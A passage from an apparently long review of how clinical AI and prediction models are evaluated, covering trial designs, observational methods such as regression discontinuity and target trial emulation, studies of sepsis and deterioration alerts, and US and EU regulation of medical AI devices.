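Comparing all the patients makes version 2 look better than usual care and as good as version 1. The correct comparison uses only patients who joined in year 2, and it shows that version 2 is no better than usual care and worse than version 1. Including the earlier controls would narrow the margin of error here by only about an eighth.

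Researchers can also use the arms that ran in both years to estimate the trend and adjust for it. This works only if the trend is the same in every arm, which is doubtful when clinicians learn from the tool. If they learned from version 1 and applied the lessons to control patients, usual care would have improved. Even a comparison within year 2 would then measure what version 2 adds for clinicians who had already learned from version 1.

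A platform trial takes less time to set up and needs fewer approvals and control patients. Each version of a model still needs enough patients and follow-up of its own, so a version that developers replace after six months may leave the trial before anyone knows whether it worked.

A hospital can also update a model within a trial arm. Fosset and colleagues describe a sepsis model whose calibration deteriorates in patients aged 70 and over. The hospital switches off alerts for these patients, recalibrates the model, runs it silently for seven days and then switches the alerts back on. At the Boston rate, a hospital with 20,000 stays a year would see only about 13 sepsis cases a week across all ages, so the silent run could detect technical faults but not a moderate loss of accuracy.

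Fosset and colleagues suggest estimating what would have happened without the update using the parametric g-formula, a statistical method that simulates patients' outcomes under each sequence of versions. The estimates are reliable only if researchers have measured and correctly modelled whatever else changed at the same time. Testing the updated version in a separate trial arm avoids most of these assumptions but requires more patients.

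### Language models that keep changing

Some developers may want to adjust a language model continuously, which would produce far too many versions to test each in its own trial arm. Rosenthal and colleagues have proposed "dynamic deployment" for trials of such models. As Fosset and colleagues describe it, the model keeps adapting while in use, and researchers monitor its behaviour in real time.

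If such a trial keeps a randomised control group throughout, it can test the whole updating process instead of one fixed model. Researchers then don't have to freeze the model or restart the trial after every change. But the result is an average over all the versions. Suppose three versions each handle a third of the visits. The first two each prevent 10 treatment errors per 1,000 visits, and the third causes 5 extra. The average is 5 errors prevented per 1,000 visits, even though the third version, now in use, is harmful.

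Monitoring might detect this if the third version's mistakes are obvious. Otherwise, researchers would have to compare the latest version with the control group separately, and they might not have enough patients. Dynamic deployment is therefore most useful for deciding whether to trust a developer's updating process. If a trial can enrol patients as quickly as AI Consult's did, freezing the model for 12 weeks may be simpler.

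### Biases that remain after randomisation

In *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, Genin and Grote (2021) argue that random assignment is necessary but not sufficient, because biases can arise after it. They are particularly concerned about trials with many patients but few clinicians. Of the seven completed trials they discuss, three involved only six clinicians each.

If a trial randomly divides three senior and three junior doctors into two groups of three, there is a one-in-ten chance that all three seniors will be in the same group. The effect of AI would then be mixed up with the effect of experience. Experience can also change how doctors use a tool. Genin and Grote cite a study of skin cancer diagnosis in which less experienced doctors often accepted advice that contradicted their own diagnosis, even when they had been confident in it. Experienced doctors gained little on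 average, and when they changed a diagnosis they had been confident in, they tended to be wrong.

Genin and Grote recommend randomising each pairing of doctor and patient, so that every doctor works both with and without the tool. This balances doctors' experience between the groups, but it lets them apply what they learn from the tool when working without it, which would have hidden much of INSPIRE's effect. Their design suits tools whose effect ends with each case, while randomising many matched hospitals is better for tools that may change doctors' habits. The number of clinicians can matter even in large trials. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* describes one with 15,965 patients but only 39 physicians.

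Doctors may also work harder because they feel they are competing with the software. In one colonoscopy trial, researchers tried to prevent this by giving the control group a sham system that highlighted bubbles and faeces. Genin and Grote object that the sham distracted the control doctors and so made the real system look better. They suggest having a person generate alerts for the control group, although the trial would then compare AI with human help rather than no help.

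Their concern about novelty is a strong objection to short comparisons. In the first weeks, clinicians may pay unusual attention to a tool or not yet know how to use it. INSPIRE dealt with this by excluding its six-month introduction from the analysis, and the reduction lasted for the 15 months that followed. A hospital that runs a 14-week comparison could extend it by another 14 weeks to check whether the effect fades.

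Technical failures can also bias a trial. When Google Health tested an eye-screening system in Thai clinics, the software rejected more than a fifth of the images, often because of poor lighting. If a trial counted only patients with usable images, well-equipped clinics would be overrepresented in the AI group. Researchers can avoid this by analysing every patient in the group they were assigned to, as PRECISE plans to do.

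### Consent and clinicians' skills

PRECISE and the INSPIRE pneumonia trial both enrolled patients without their consent. Emory's ethics board allowed this for PRECISE because it considered the risk minimal and consent impracticable during emergency treatment. In PRECISE, clinicians choose between two common fluids and can ignore the message. Asking for consent could delay treatment and exclude the sickest patients, and it would bring back much of the work that automation removes.

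But the PRECISE message describes patients as having "a potential mortality benefit from balanced crystalloids". The software classifies control patients the same way, but their doctors see no message. Withholding it is defensible only if the benefit is uncertain. It is uncertain, because the evidence comes from secondary analyses of earlier trials, but the message could make this clearer.

A waiver of consent is harder to justify when a model recommends withholding treatment or when its advice could do serious harm before anyone notices. Even in low-risk trials, hospitals could tell patients that they randomise some alerts and let them opt out. The software would need only one more rule to exclude patients who opted out.

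These trials test how clinicians make decisions, so clinicians are subjects too. Genin and Grote warn that junior doctors who rely on AI may never develop the skills of their senior colleagues. A tool that works well with today's doctors could then do worse with the next generation, who might not notice its mistakes. In the INSPIRE pneumonia trial, doctors' own first choices improved, which is somewhat encouraging, but the trial lasted less than two years and concerned a simple decision. To detect a loss of skill, a hospital could occasionally hide the AI's output for randomly chosen low-risk cases and check whether unaided decisions get worse over the years.

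## Estimating benefit without a new randomised trial

Hospitals often switch a model on for every patient at once, as the San Diego emergency departments did with COMPOSER, which leaves no randomised control group. Researchers can still estimate the benefit by combining older studies or by analysing the records of the rollout. Each method relies on an assumption in place of random assignment, so the estimate is only as trustworthy as that assumption is plausible for the particular model.

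### Linking accuracy to known treatment effects

Assessors of diagnostic tests faced this problem long before machine learning. *Evidence synthesis to inform model-based cost-effectiveness evaluations of diagnostic tests* notes that trials of tests are often impractical, so some assessors use linked evidence instead. They take a test's accuracy from one group of studies and the effect of treatment from another, and combine them.

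Lord, Irwig and Simes (2006), in *When Is Measuring Sensitivity and Specificity Sufficient To Evaluate a Diagnostic Test*, set out when this is legitimate. If a new test is about as sensitive as the old one but safer or more specific, accuracy studies are enough. A more sensitive test also finds extra cases, and the treatment trials enrolled only patients whom the old test could find. Doctors then need a new trial unless they have good reason to believe one of two things:

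- the extra patients have the same type and range of disease as the patients in the treatment trials, or
- the treatment works equally well across the whole range of disease.

*Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes* (Staub, Lord and colleagues) gives the example of blood clots in the lung, where CT finds milder cases than the older lung scan. Suppose the old scan finds 60 of every 100 patients with a clot and CT finds 80. Blood thinners prevent 30% of deaths from clots but cause fatal bleeding in 1% of patients. If the 20 extra patients have a 20% risk of dying from the clot, treatment lowers that risk by 6 percentage points and adds a 1-point risk of fatal bleeding, so it saves one of the 20. If their clots are so small that the risk is only 2%, treatment lowers it by 0.6 points but still adds the 1-point bleeding risk, so the more sensitive scan slightly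 increases deaths.

Researchers can check this without a trial of the test. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* recommends studies that group patients by test result and measure each group's prognosis. These studies would show whether the extra patients are at enough risk to benefit from treatment.

If a new version of a sepsis model flags the same septic patients as the old one with fewer false alarms, it meets the conditions set by Lord and colleagues, and a hospital could adopt it based on accuracy alone. Equal sensitivity is not enough to show that the two versions flag the same patients, because they can catch the same number of patients but different ones.

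Early warning models fit the conditions for linked evidence badly. COMPOSER predicts sepsis up to four hours before it begins, whereas a typical trial of sepsis treatment enrols patients who already have it. Linked evidence also assumes that a positive result leads to treatment, which is reasonable for a scan a doctor ordered but much less so for an alert nobody asked for. A hospital would therefore have to multiply the expected benefit by the share of alerts its staff act on.

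### TREWS and the problem of who responds

Records from a live model include the clinicians' responses. The best-known study of this kind is *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams and colleagues, 2022). It covered 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals that used TREWS, a warning system from Johns Hopkins University. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that patients whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours had an adjusted death rate 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) than patients whose clinicians did not. This was a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies adjusted death rates of about 14.3% and 17.6%. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also cites a 1.85-hour reduction in the median time to the first antibiotic order.

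TREWS was running for all of these patients, so the study had no group treated without it. It compared patients whose alerts got a prompt response with those whose alerts got a slow one or none. Nobody assigned clinicians to respond promptly, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. One likely difference, mentioned in Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, is that an alert may have gone unanswered because the care team was small or overwhelmed. Patients of an overwhelmed team could do worse with or without an alert. Clinicians may also have confirmed alerts fastest for the patients who looked sickest, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

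The researchers adjusted for how ill patients were when they arrived. They could instead have matched each patient who received a prompt response with a similar patient who did not. Both methods account only for what the hospital recorded, and few hospitals record how busy a nurse was when an alert came.

Later writers have sometimes dropped these qualifications. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a "prospective multisite trial" that showed reduced sepsis mortality, although Adams and colleagues described only an association.

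### The rapid-response alerts in New Jersey

In July 2026 Thomas Nahass and colleagues published a larger study of the Epic Deterioration Index in *NEJM AI*. The index scores a patient's risk of serious decline from 0 to 100 and updates every 15 minutes. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, set the software to message the hospital's rapid response team when a patient's score reached 60. This team of critical care staff comes to the bedside when a patient is getting worse. According to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026), the software sent no message if the patient was already in intensive care, was receiving comfort care only, or had triggered another urgent alert within the previous six hours.

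Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports a comparison of high-risk patients before and after the AI tool's rollout, with a total of 23,132 patients at 11 hospitals.

| High-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Rapid response team activated | 25.3% | 37.5% |

Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death fell by 18%. Pennic's headline described this as an 18% cut in mortality. But with a starting death rate of 23.1%, an 18% fall in the odds lowers the rate to about 19.8%, a relative cut of roughly 14%.

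The unadjusted odds fell by 24%, so adjustment removed about a quarter of the apparent benefit. The patients after the rollout were evidently less ill to begin with. The adjustment accounted for the differences the researchers could measure, but because those favoured the later group, it is more likely that unmeasured differences did too.

The definition of a high-risk patient is one possible cause. Suppose that 1,000 patients reach a score of 60 before the rollout and 231 of them die. Afterwards, newly trained nurses record vital signs more often, so the software also catches brief peaks in 300 less ill patients, 15 of whom die. The death rate is now 246 of 1,300, or 18.9%, a fall of 4.2 points, even though no patient's outcome changed. To check for this, researchers can see whether the share of all admissions that reach 60 has changed, or compare deaths among all patients instead of only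 high-risk ones.

The rollout raises further doubts. Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2024 that the group began a pilot at its main hospital in May 2023, added three more hospitals later that year and extended the alerts to the whole system in March 2024. Some hospitals were still moving to Epic's record system, a change due to finish that October. A hospital that had just switched might have had unusual problems in its "before" period. The group also trained staff and refined the alerts during this period. Deaths in hospital can also fall if rapid response teams prompt more conversations about hospice care and more patients leave to die elsewhere.

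The rise in team activations does not easily explain the whole fall in deaths. The teams went to about 12 more patients per 100, while deaths fell by about 3.3 per 100 after adjustment. If the extra visits explained the whole fall, they would have prevented about 27 deaths per 100 extra patients seen, yet only 23 of every 100 high-risk patients were dying before the rollout. Some of the fall must have had other causes. The teams may have reached other patients sooner, or ward staff may have become more watchful, but changes unrelated to the alerts could also have contributed.

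The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts and automatic messages. The score may not be the most important part. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores in 362,926 patient encounters and found that NEWS, which a nurse can calculate by hand, predicted deterioration better than Epic's index. At the high-risk threshold, the median warning was one hour with Epic's index and eight hours with NEWS. A hospital that based its messages to the rapid response team on NEWS might do as well or better.

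A staggered rollout allows a stronger comparison than a simple before-and-after one. Researchers can take the change in the death rate at hospitals that have switched the alerts on and subtract the change over the same months at hospitals that have not. If the rate fell by 4 percentage points in the first group and 3 in the second, the estimated benefit of the alerts would be 1 point. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that death rates in both groups would have followed the same trend without the alerts. That is questionable when a large teaching hospital goes first and community hospitals follow.

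### Comparing patients on either side of the alert threshold

An alert threshold allows a comparison between patients in the same hospital over the same period. If the threshold is 65, a patient whose score peaks at 65.1 gets an alert and one whose score peaks at 64.9 does not. A difference this small is largely due to chance, such as the exact minute when a nurse measured the patient's blood pressure. Patients just below and just above the threshold should therefore be alike in everything except the alert. A regression discontinuity study uses this near-random assignment.

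Risk rises with the score, so researchers cannot simply compare everyone above the threshold with everyone below. They fit a line to the results on each side and measure the gap between the lines at the threshold. In this invented example, the outcome is an emergency such as a transfer to intensive care:

| Highest score | Alert | Patients with an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | 24% |
| 62 | No | 26% |
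| 64 | No | 28% |
| 66 | Yes | 22% |
| 68 | Yes | 24% |
| 70 | Yes | 26% |

On both sides of the threshold, the risk rises by 1 percentage point for each point of score. At the threshold of 65, the line for scores below it reaches 29% and the line for scores above it reaches 21%, so the alert prevents emergencies in 8 of every 100 patients there. The patients with alerts were sicker, so comparing the two groups' averages (26% without alerts and 24% with them) would suggest a benefit of only 2 points.

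This estimate holds only for patients with scores near 65. To estimate the alert's effect at a score of 85, researchers would have to extend the lower line 20 points past the last patient without an alert and assume that the risk keeps rising at the same rate. The effect may also be different far from 65, because doctors probably already know that a patient with a score of 85 is in danger, and a patient with a score of 45 may have no emergency to prevent.

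*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) used this design to study the same Epic index at Stanford Hospital. When a score reached 65, the software alerted the patient's nurse and doctor and prompted them to meet and work through a checklist. Four general medical units admitted 9,938 patients while the alerts were live, and 963 of these patients had a highest score within 7 points of the threshold. At the threshold, the alert reduced emergencies (a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest) by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

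The researchers tested the design in several ways. Patients on either side of the threshold were similar in age and existing illnesses. The number of patients might have jumped at 65 if staff had been delaying entries to avoid an alert, but it did not. In a placebo test, they repeated the analysis on patients whose scores the software had calculated but not shown to anyone, and found no significant gap at 65. These checks make the study better evidence of cause and effect than a simple before-and-after comparison.

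The study is still weak evidence about how much patients benefit. The estimate depends on how close to the threshold patients must be to be included, and it was no longer statistically significant when researchers included patients more than 9 points away. Deaths fell by an estimated 0.4 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 5.6. Narrowing that interval to 1 percentage point either side of the estimate would take about 36 times as many patients. More than half of the patients whose score reached 65 went on to score above 72, where the study provides little information for the hospital.

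The choice of outcome is also debatable. Stanford counted a call to the rapid response team as a bad result, but in New Jersey the alert was meant to prompt such calls. If the Stanford alerts led nurses and doctors to deal with problems themselves instead of calling the team, the number of emergencies would fall even if patients were no better off. The separate estimates for transfers to intensive care (a fall of 7.5 points) and for team calls and cardiac arrests (a fall of 4.1 points) were both too uncertain to settle this.

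Using the highest score can also hide part of the benefit. Prompt treatment can stop a score from rising, so a patient who would have reached 75 may peak at 66. The group just above the threshold would then contain sicker patients than the group just below. Gallo and colleagues found no sign of this in the distribution of scores.

Some hospitals do not send an alert for every patient above the threshold. *Can routine assessment of older people's mental health lead to improved outcomes* distinguishes a "sharp" design, in which the threshold fully decides who receives the intervention, from a "fuzzy" one, in which it only changes the probability. In a fuzzy design, researchers divide the gap in outcomes at the threshold by the gap in the share of patients who had an alert. If emergencies fall by 8 percentage points at the threshold, and 80% of patients just above it receive an alert and none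 just below it do, the alert prevents emergencies in 10 of every 100 patients who receive one because they crossed the threshold. This assumes that nothing else changes there.

RWJBarnabas could run such an analysis at its own threshold of 60, with far more patients than Stanford had. Changes in the record system or in the care of all patients would affect both sides of the threshold equally, so a clear difference in deaths between patients just above and just below 60 would answer several objections to the before-and-after result. If there were no difference, the result would be harder to interpret, because staff training may have improved care on both sides.

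### Imitating the trial that nobody ran

Many errors in studies of records come from comparisons that no trial would make. Target trial emulation, a method that Miguel Hernán and James Robins set out in 2016, is meant to prevent them. Researchers first write the protocol of the randomised trial they would have liked to run, then follow it as closely as the records allow. For the New Jersey alerts, the protocol might look like this:

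| | In the trial | In the records | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Ward patients whose score reaches 60 for the first time | The same, with the model run on old records to find such patients from before the launch | Including only patients who later received a certain diagnosis, since alerts can change who receives it |
| Starting time | The moment the score reaches 60 | The same moment in both periods, whether or not anyone saw an alert | Starting the clock when a clinician responds |
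| Strategies | Show the alert or hide it | Alerts live or not yet live | Comparing patients whose clinicians responded with those whose clinicians did not |
| Outcome | Death within 30 days of the starting time | Deaths in hospital and after discharge | Counting only deaths in hospital |

In a trial, a patient becomes eligible, joins a group and starts follow-up at the same moment. If an analysis of records separates these steps, a useless intervention can appear to save lives.

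Suppose researchers want to know whether responding to a sepsis alert within three hours prevents deaths, and in truth it makes no difference. The software flags 1,000 patients, and 10 die in the first three hours before anyone responds. At three hours, clinicians respond to half of the 990 survivors. In each half, 99 of 495 patients later die.

| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
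| Response within three hours | 495 | 99 | 20.0% |
| No response within three hours | 505 | 109 | 21.6% |

The response appears to prevent 1.6 deaths per 100 patients. The whole difference comes from the 10 early deaths, which are all counted in the group without a response. Epidemiologists call this error immortal time bias, because patients had to survive three hours to be counted in the other group.

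The simplest solution is to start follow-up for everyone three hours after the alert and leave out patients who have already died. The death rate is then 20% in both groups. But this analysis cannot show whether a faster response would have saved the 10 who died early. To include them, researchers can copy each patient's record at the time of the alert and put one copy in each group. They stop following a copy once the patient's care no longer fits its group, and give extra weight to similar patients who remain. A patient who dies after one hour without a response fits both groups because the three hours had not run out, so the death counts in both. The death rate is then 20.8% in each group.

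The TREWS study also divided patients by what happened in the three hours after the alert. This bias could have affected its estimate, by an amount that depends on how many patients died in those hours and how the analysis treated them. In the example, a 1% early death rate produces a false benefit about half as large as the one Adams and colleagues reported.

Emulation prevents mistakes in study design, but patients from before and after a launch may still differ in ways that the hospital never recorded. The method is therefore most convincing when both groups come from the same months and some patients had no alert for a reason unrelated to how ill they were, such as a delay in installing the software.

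### When hospitals could rely on such evidence

The reported benefits are about as large as the possible errors. The studies from San Diego, Johns Hopkins and New Jersey estimated that deaths fell by 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points among their patients. The two invented examples above produced false benefits of 1.6 and 4.2 points, so none of these studies can establish by itself that a model saves lives.

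A hospital may not need that much certainty if the action is fairly harmless and easy to stop. An extra bedside visit from a rapid response team takes staff time but rarely injures anyone. A hospital whose team has time for more visits could reasonably copy the New Jersey alerts if it watches for delays in the team's other work. Linked evidence can justify replacing one model with another that flags the same patients and raises fewer false alarms. A regression discontinuity study suits a hospital that already uses an alert and wants to know whether to move the threshold by a few points, because the change would affect only patients near the threshold.

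The case for randomisation is strongest when a model leads doctors to give treatment that can do serious harm, or to withhold treatment, because a small error in the estimated benefit could then hide a harmful model. Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson (2012) go further in *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials*, arguing that doctors and the public may be seriously misled about the safety and effectiveness of diagnostic tests in general, because researchers rarely evaluate them in randomised trials. Gallo and colleagues also regard randomised trials as the gold standard, but point out that cost, technical difficulties and ethical concerns prevent many hospitals from running them.

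Earlier results give some support to the stricter view. Gallo and colleagues cite a review that found only one trial of early warning scores that randomised individual patients. In that trial, published in 2014, a rapid response team received automatic alerts, much as at RWJBarnabas, and there was no significant difference in transfers to intensive care. The trial did not test Epic's index, so it does not contradict the New Jersey study, but it is a reason to test the newer alerts in a randomised trial.

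Cost was probably not the main obstacle in New Jersey. RWJBarnabas refined the alerts at its main hospital, tried them at three more and then extended them to the rest. If it had added the remaining hospitals a few at a time, in random order, it would have had a small stepped-wedge trial that required little more than a slower rollout.

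## What regulators require before a model is sold

In the United States and the European Union, a company can usually sell a clinical prediction model once it has shown that the model is accurate, and some software needs no review at all. Epic, for example, did not have to run a trial before hospitals switched on its index, nor did RWJBarnabas have to randomise its rollout. Regulators also let companies agree future updates in advance. A few schemes admit products before anyone has shown that they help, on condition that their makers collect evidence.

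### Substantial equivalence

Nearly all AI devices on the US market arrived through a process called 510(k), named after a section of the law. To prove substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, called the predicate, the company has to show that:

- the new device has the same intended use as the predicate, and
- it uses the same technology, or different technology that raises no new kinds of safety question and is as safe and effective.

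510(k) clearance does not require a prospective test on people (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*). If the predicate, the earlier device used for comparison, finds suspected strokes on brain scans, the new software has to find them about as well. The company does not have to show that patients recover better, because it does not claim that they do.

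Regulators often accept accuracy on stored scans or records as sufficient evidence. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* covers 61 devices that went through an ordinary 510(k) review. Of these, 44 had a retrospective clinical analysis, five had a prospective trial and 12 had no clinical testing. Abulibdeh and colleagues warn that gaps in evidence can pass from one generation of devices to the next, because the predicate (the existing device a new one is compared with) may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older product.

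Two other routes are stricter, and few AI products use them. De Novo classification is for new types of device with low or moderate risk, and the company must show safety and effectiveness without a predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

Kim (2026) argues that equivalence is incompatible with machine learning and that the FDA should stop regulating medical AI as a device. The overlap figures from Nercessian and colleagues lend this some support, since even very similar models can flag quite different patients. Equivalence makes more sense for a narrow task such as measuring an angle on an X-ray, where the product only has to give the correct answer.

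Companies may do more testing than the public can see. *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices* argues that critics sometimes mistake limited disclosure for weak validation. Abulibdeh's team partly agrees, telling AuntMinnie in *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* that missing public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep". But a hospital cannot use evidence that only the company and the FDA have seen.

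### Software that needs no FDA review

In 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026 and sets out how the agency interprets the law. Software falls outside review only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings.
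2. It works with the kind of medical information that clinicians use in a patient's care, such as symptoms, single test results and published guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The main change in 2026 concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. This software fails the third condition, so it is still legally a device. But the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency gives pairs of examples to show what this policy does and doesn't cover.

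| FDA does not intend to enforce its rules | FDA still regulates |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts such an event within the next 24 hours |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |
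| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |

Urgency matters because a clinician in a hurry has no time to check the software's reasoning. The FDA also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, which is stronger under time pressure. The agency therefore treats sepsis and stroke alarms as devices, along with software that warns of deterioration from hourly pulse and oxygen readings. Epic's sepsis model and Deterioration Index appear to fit these descriptions, although the FDA's guidance is not binding.

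A language model like AI Consult might avoid review in the United States. The FDA treats some software leniently, including software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, as long as a clinician reviews and finalises the result. The developer would still have to explain the basis for the advice and ensure that the tool isn't used for urgent decisions.

The fourth condition in effect relies on the clinician, rather than the regulator, to check the software. The FDA recommends that companies describe in plain language how they built the software, what data they used and how well it performed. In one example, software trained on 100,000 cases recommends follow-up after a mammogram. It counts as a device because the company does not adequately disclose the inputs, the independence of the test data or the main reasons for each recommendation. Disclosing these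 could take the software outside FDA review without making it more accurate. A doctor can use the explanation to judge whether the advice suits one patient, but cannot tell from it whether patients in general do better with the tool.

Industry had pressed for looser rules. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) describes complaints that the 2022 version imposed conditions with no legal basis and held back new products. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls some of the old disclosure requirements "virtually impossible to meet". On 7 January 2026, the FDA also withdrew its separate guidance on how to evaluate medical software clinically, as JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports. Companies therefore have fewer official recommendations on what evidence to collect, although the new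 guidance still links to an international version of the withdrawn document.

### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

The FDA designed its rules for devices that stay the same, as the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) notes. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission, which discourages companies from retraining their models. Since December 2022, US law has let a company submit a predetermined change control plan with its product. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes in it without returning to the agency each time. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance, and it recommends three parts:

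- **A description of the changes.** The company lists the specific updates it intends to make.
- **A protocol for making and testing them.** This covers the data, the retraining method, the tests, the results an update must achieve and how it will reach users.
- **An assessment of their impact.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will limit the risks.

Under such a plan, the maker of a hypothetical sepsis model might retrain it once a year with the same inputs. Each new version must catch at least 60% of sepsis cases, and at least 14% of its alerts must be correct. The earlier version of the guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), said that test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from other sites. The company therefore tests each version at three hospitals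 that supplied none of its training data. A version that catches 63% of cases, with 15% of its alerts correct, can go to customers.

If the next version catches only 57%, the company cannot release it under the plan. It also cannot use the plan to extend the model to children, because the plan does not mention that change. A change needs a new submission if it is not in the plan or cannot meet the plan's criteria, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

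An overall accuracy requirement is not enough to protect every patient. The update that Siddappa and colleagues studied could have met such a requirement even though it neglected patients without laboratory results. A good plan would also set a minimum accuracy for each important group of patients.

Hospitals also need to know when a product has changed. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the FDA's 2024 recommendations ask companies to state on the label that the product has a plan for changes, and to describe what changed after each update. Hospitals could use these notices to decide when to repeat their own tests. A competitor seeking clearance has to compare its product with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan, so it may only have to match an older and weaker model.

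Change plans remove much of the paperwork for updating a model but provide little of the missing evidence, because the tests check the new version's predictions and not how clinicians respond to them.

### Recalls soon after clearance

If clearance lets weak products through, some of them should fail once hospitals use them. Lee and colleagues matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls, and 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance. The researchers put this early-recall rate at about twice that of all 510(k) devices.

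The 43.4% figure could exaggerate how early recalls come, since a device cleared in 2024 had no time for a late recall. But the study's survival analysis, which allows for this, shows a similar pattern. It estimated that 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five. The risk was about 3.4% in the first year and averaged less than 1% a year in the fourth and fifth.

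Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly listed companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push listed companies to launch too early. However, listed companies may also sell more units, giving users more chances to find a fault, and they may make more of the scanners and other machines that contain AI. The analysis adjusted for clearance date and medical specialty but not for sales or hardware.

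Hardware matters a great deal. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined 903 devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* and found that 43 had been recalled.

| Type of device | Devices | With a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical performance study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information about a study | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
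| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled as devices with one. The gap was much smaller after adjustment for hardware and other characteristics. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, Ren and colleagues estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, but the margins of error overlapped widely.

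The adjustment may have been excessive, because it included problems that users and manufacturers had reported, such as wrong outputs. If a lack of testing leads to wrong outputs that then lead to a recall, adjusting for those outputs hides part of the harm. The statistical method also pulls weak associations towards zero. Together, the two studies suggest that untested devices fail more often, but they do not show how many recalls a requirement for clinical studies would prevent.

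A recall also requires somebody to notice a fault. There would be no reason to recall a model that works as designed but never changes a patient's care, so recall rates are almost no help in identifying useless models.

### European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm a wrong answer could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a resulting decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. For any of these classes, the company needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices.

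The company must also write a clinical evaluation and update it after launch. This requirement is broader than substantial equivalence because the company must support its own product's claims with clinical data. But the regulation counts a correct diagnosis as a clinical benefit, so accuracy studies can often be enough. Class III devices normally need a study on people, which does not have to be randomised. Hospitals can make and use their own software under lighter rules if no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs.

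The AI Act adds a second set of duties for high-risk AI. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's assessment. The provider must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep logs, allow human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and security. None of these duties requires a trial of patient outcomes. The Act also allows a form of change plan, under which updates that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification.

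These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For uses that the Act lists directly, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, the duties start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027.

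The delay matters less for medical devices than for many other kinds of AI, because the Medical Device Regulation still applies in full. But it may affect which models hospitals use in the 2030s, because a system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A company could therefore avoid the duties for years by continuing to sell an old model without significant design changes.

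### Provisional access in Germany and the United States

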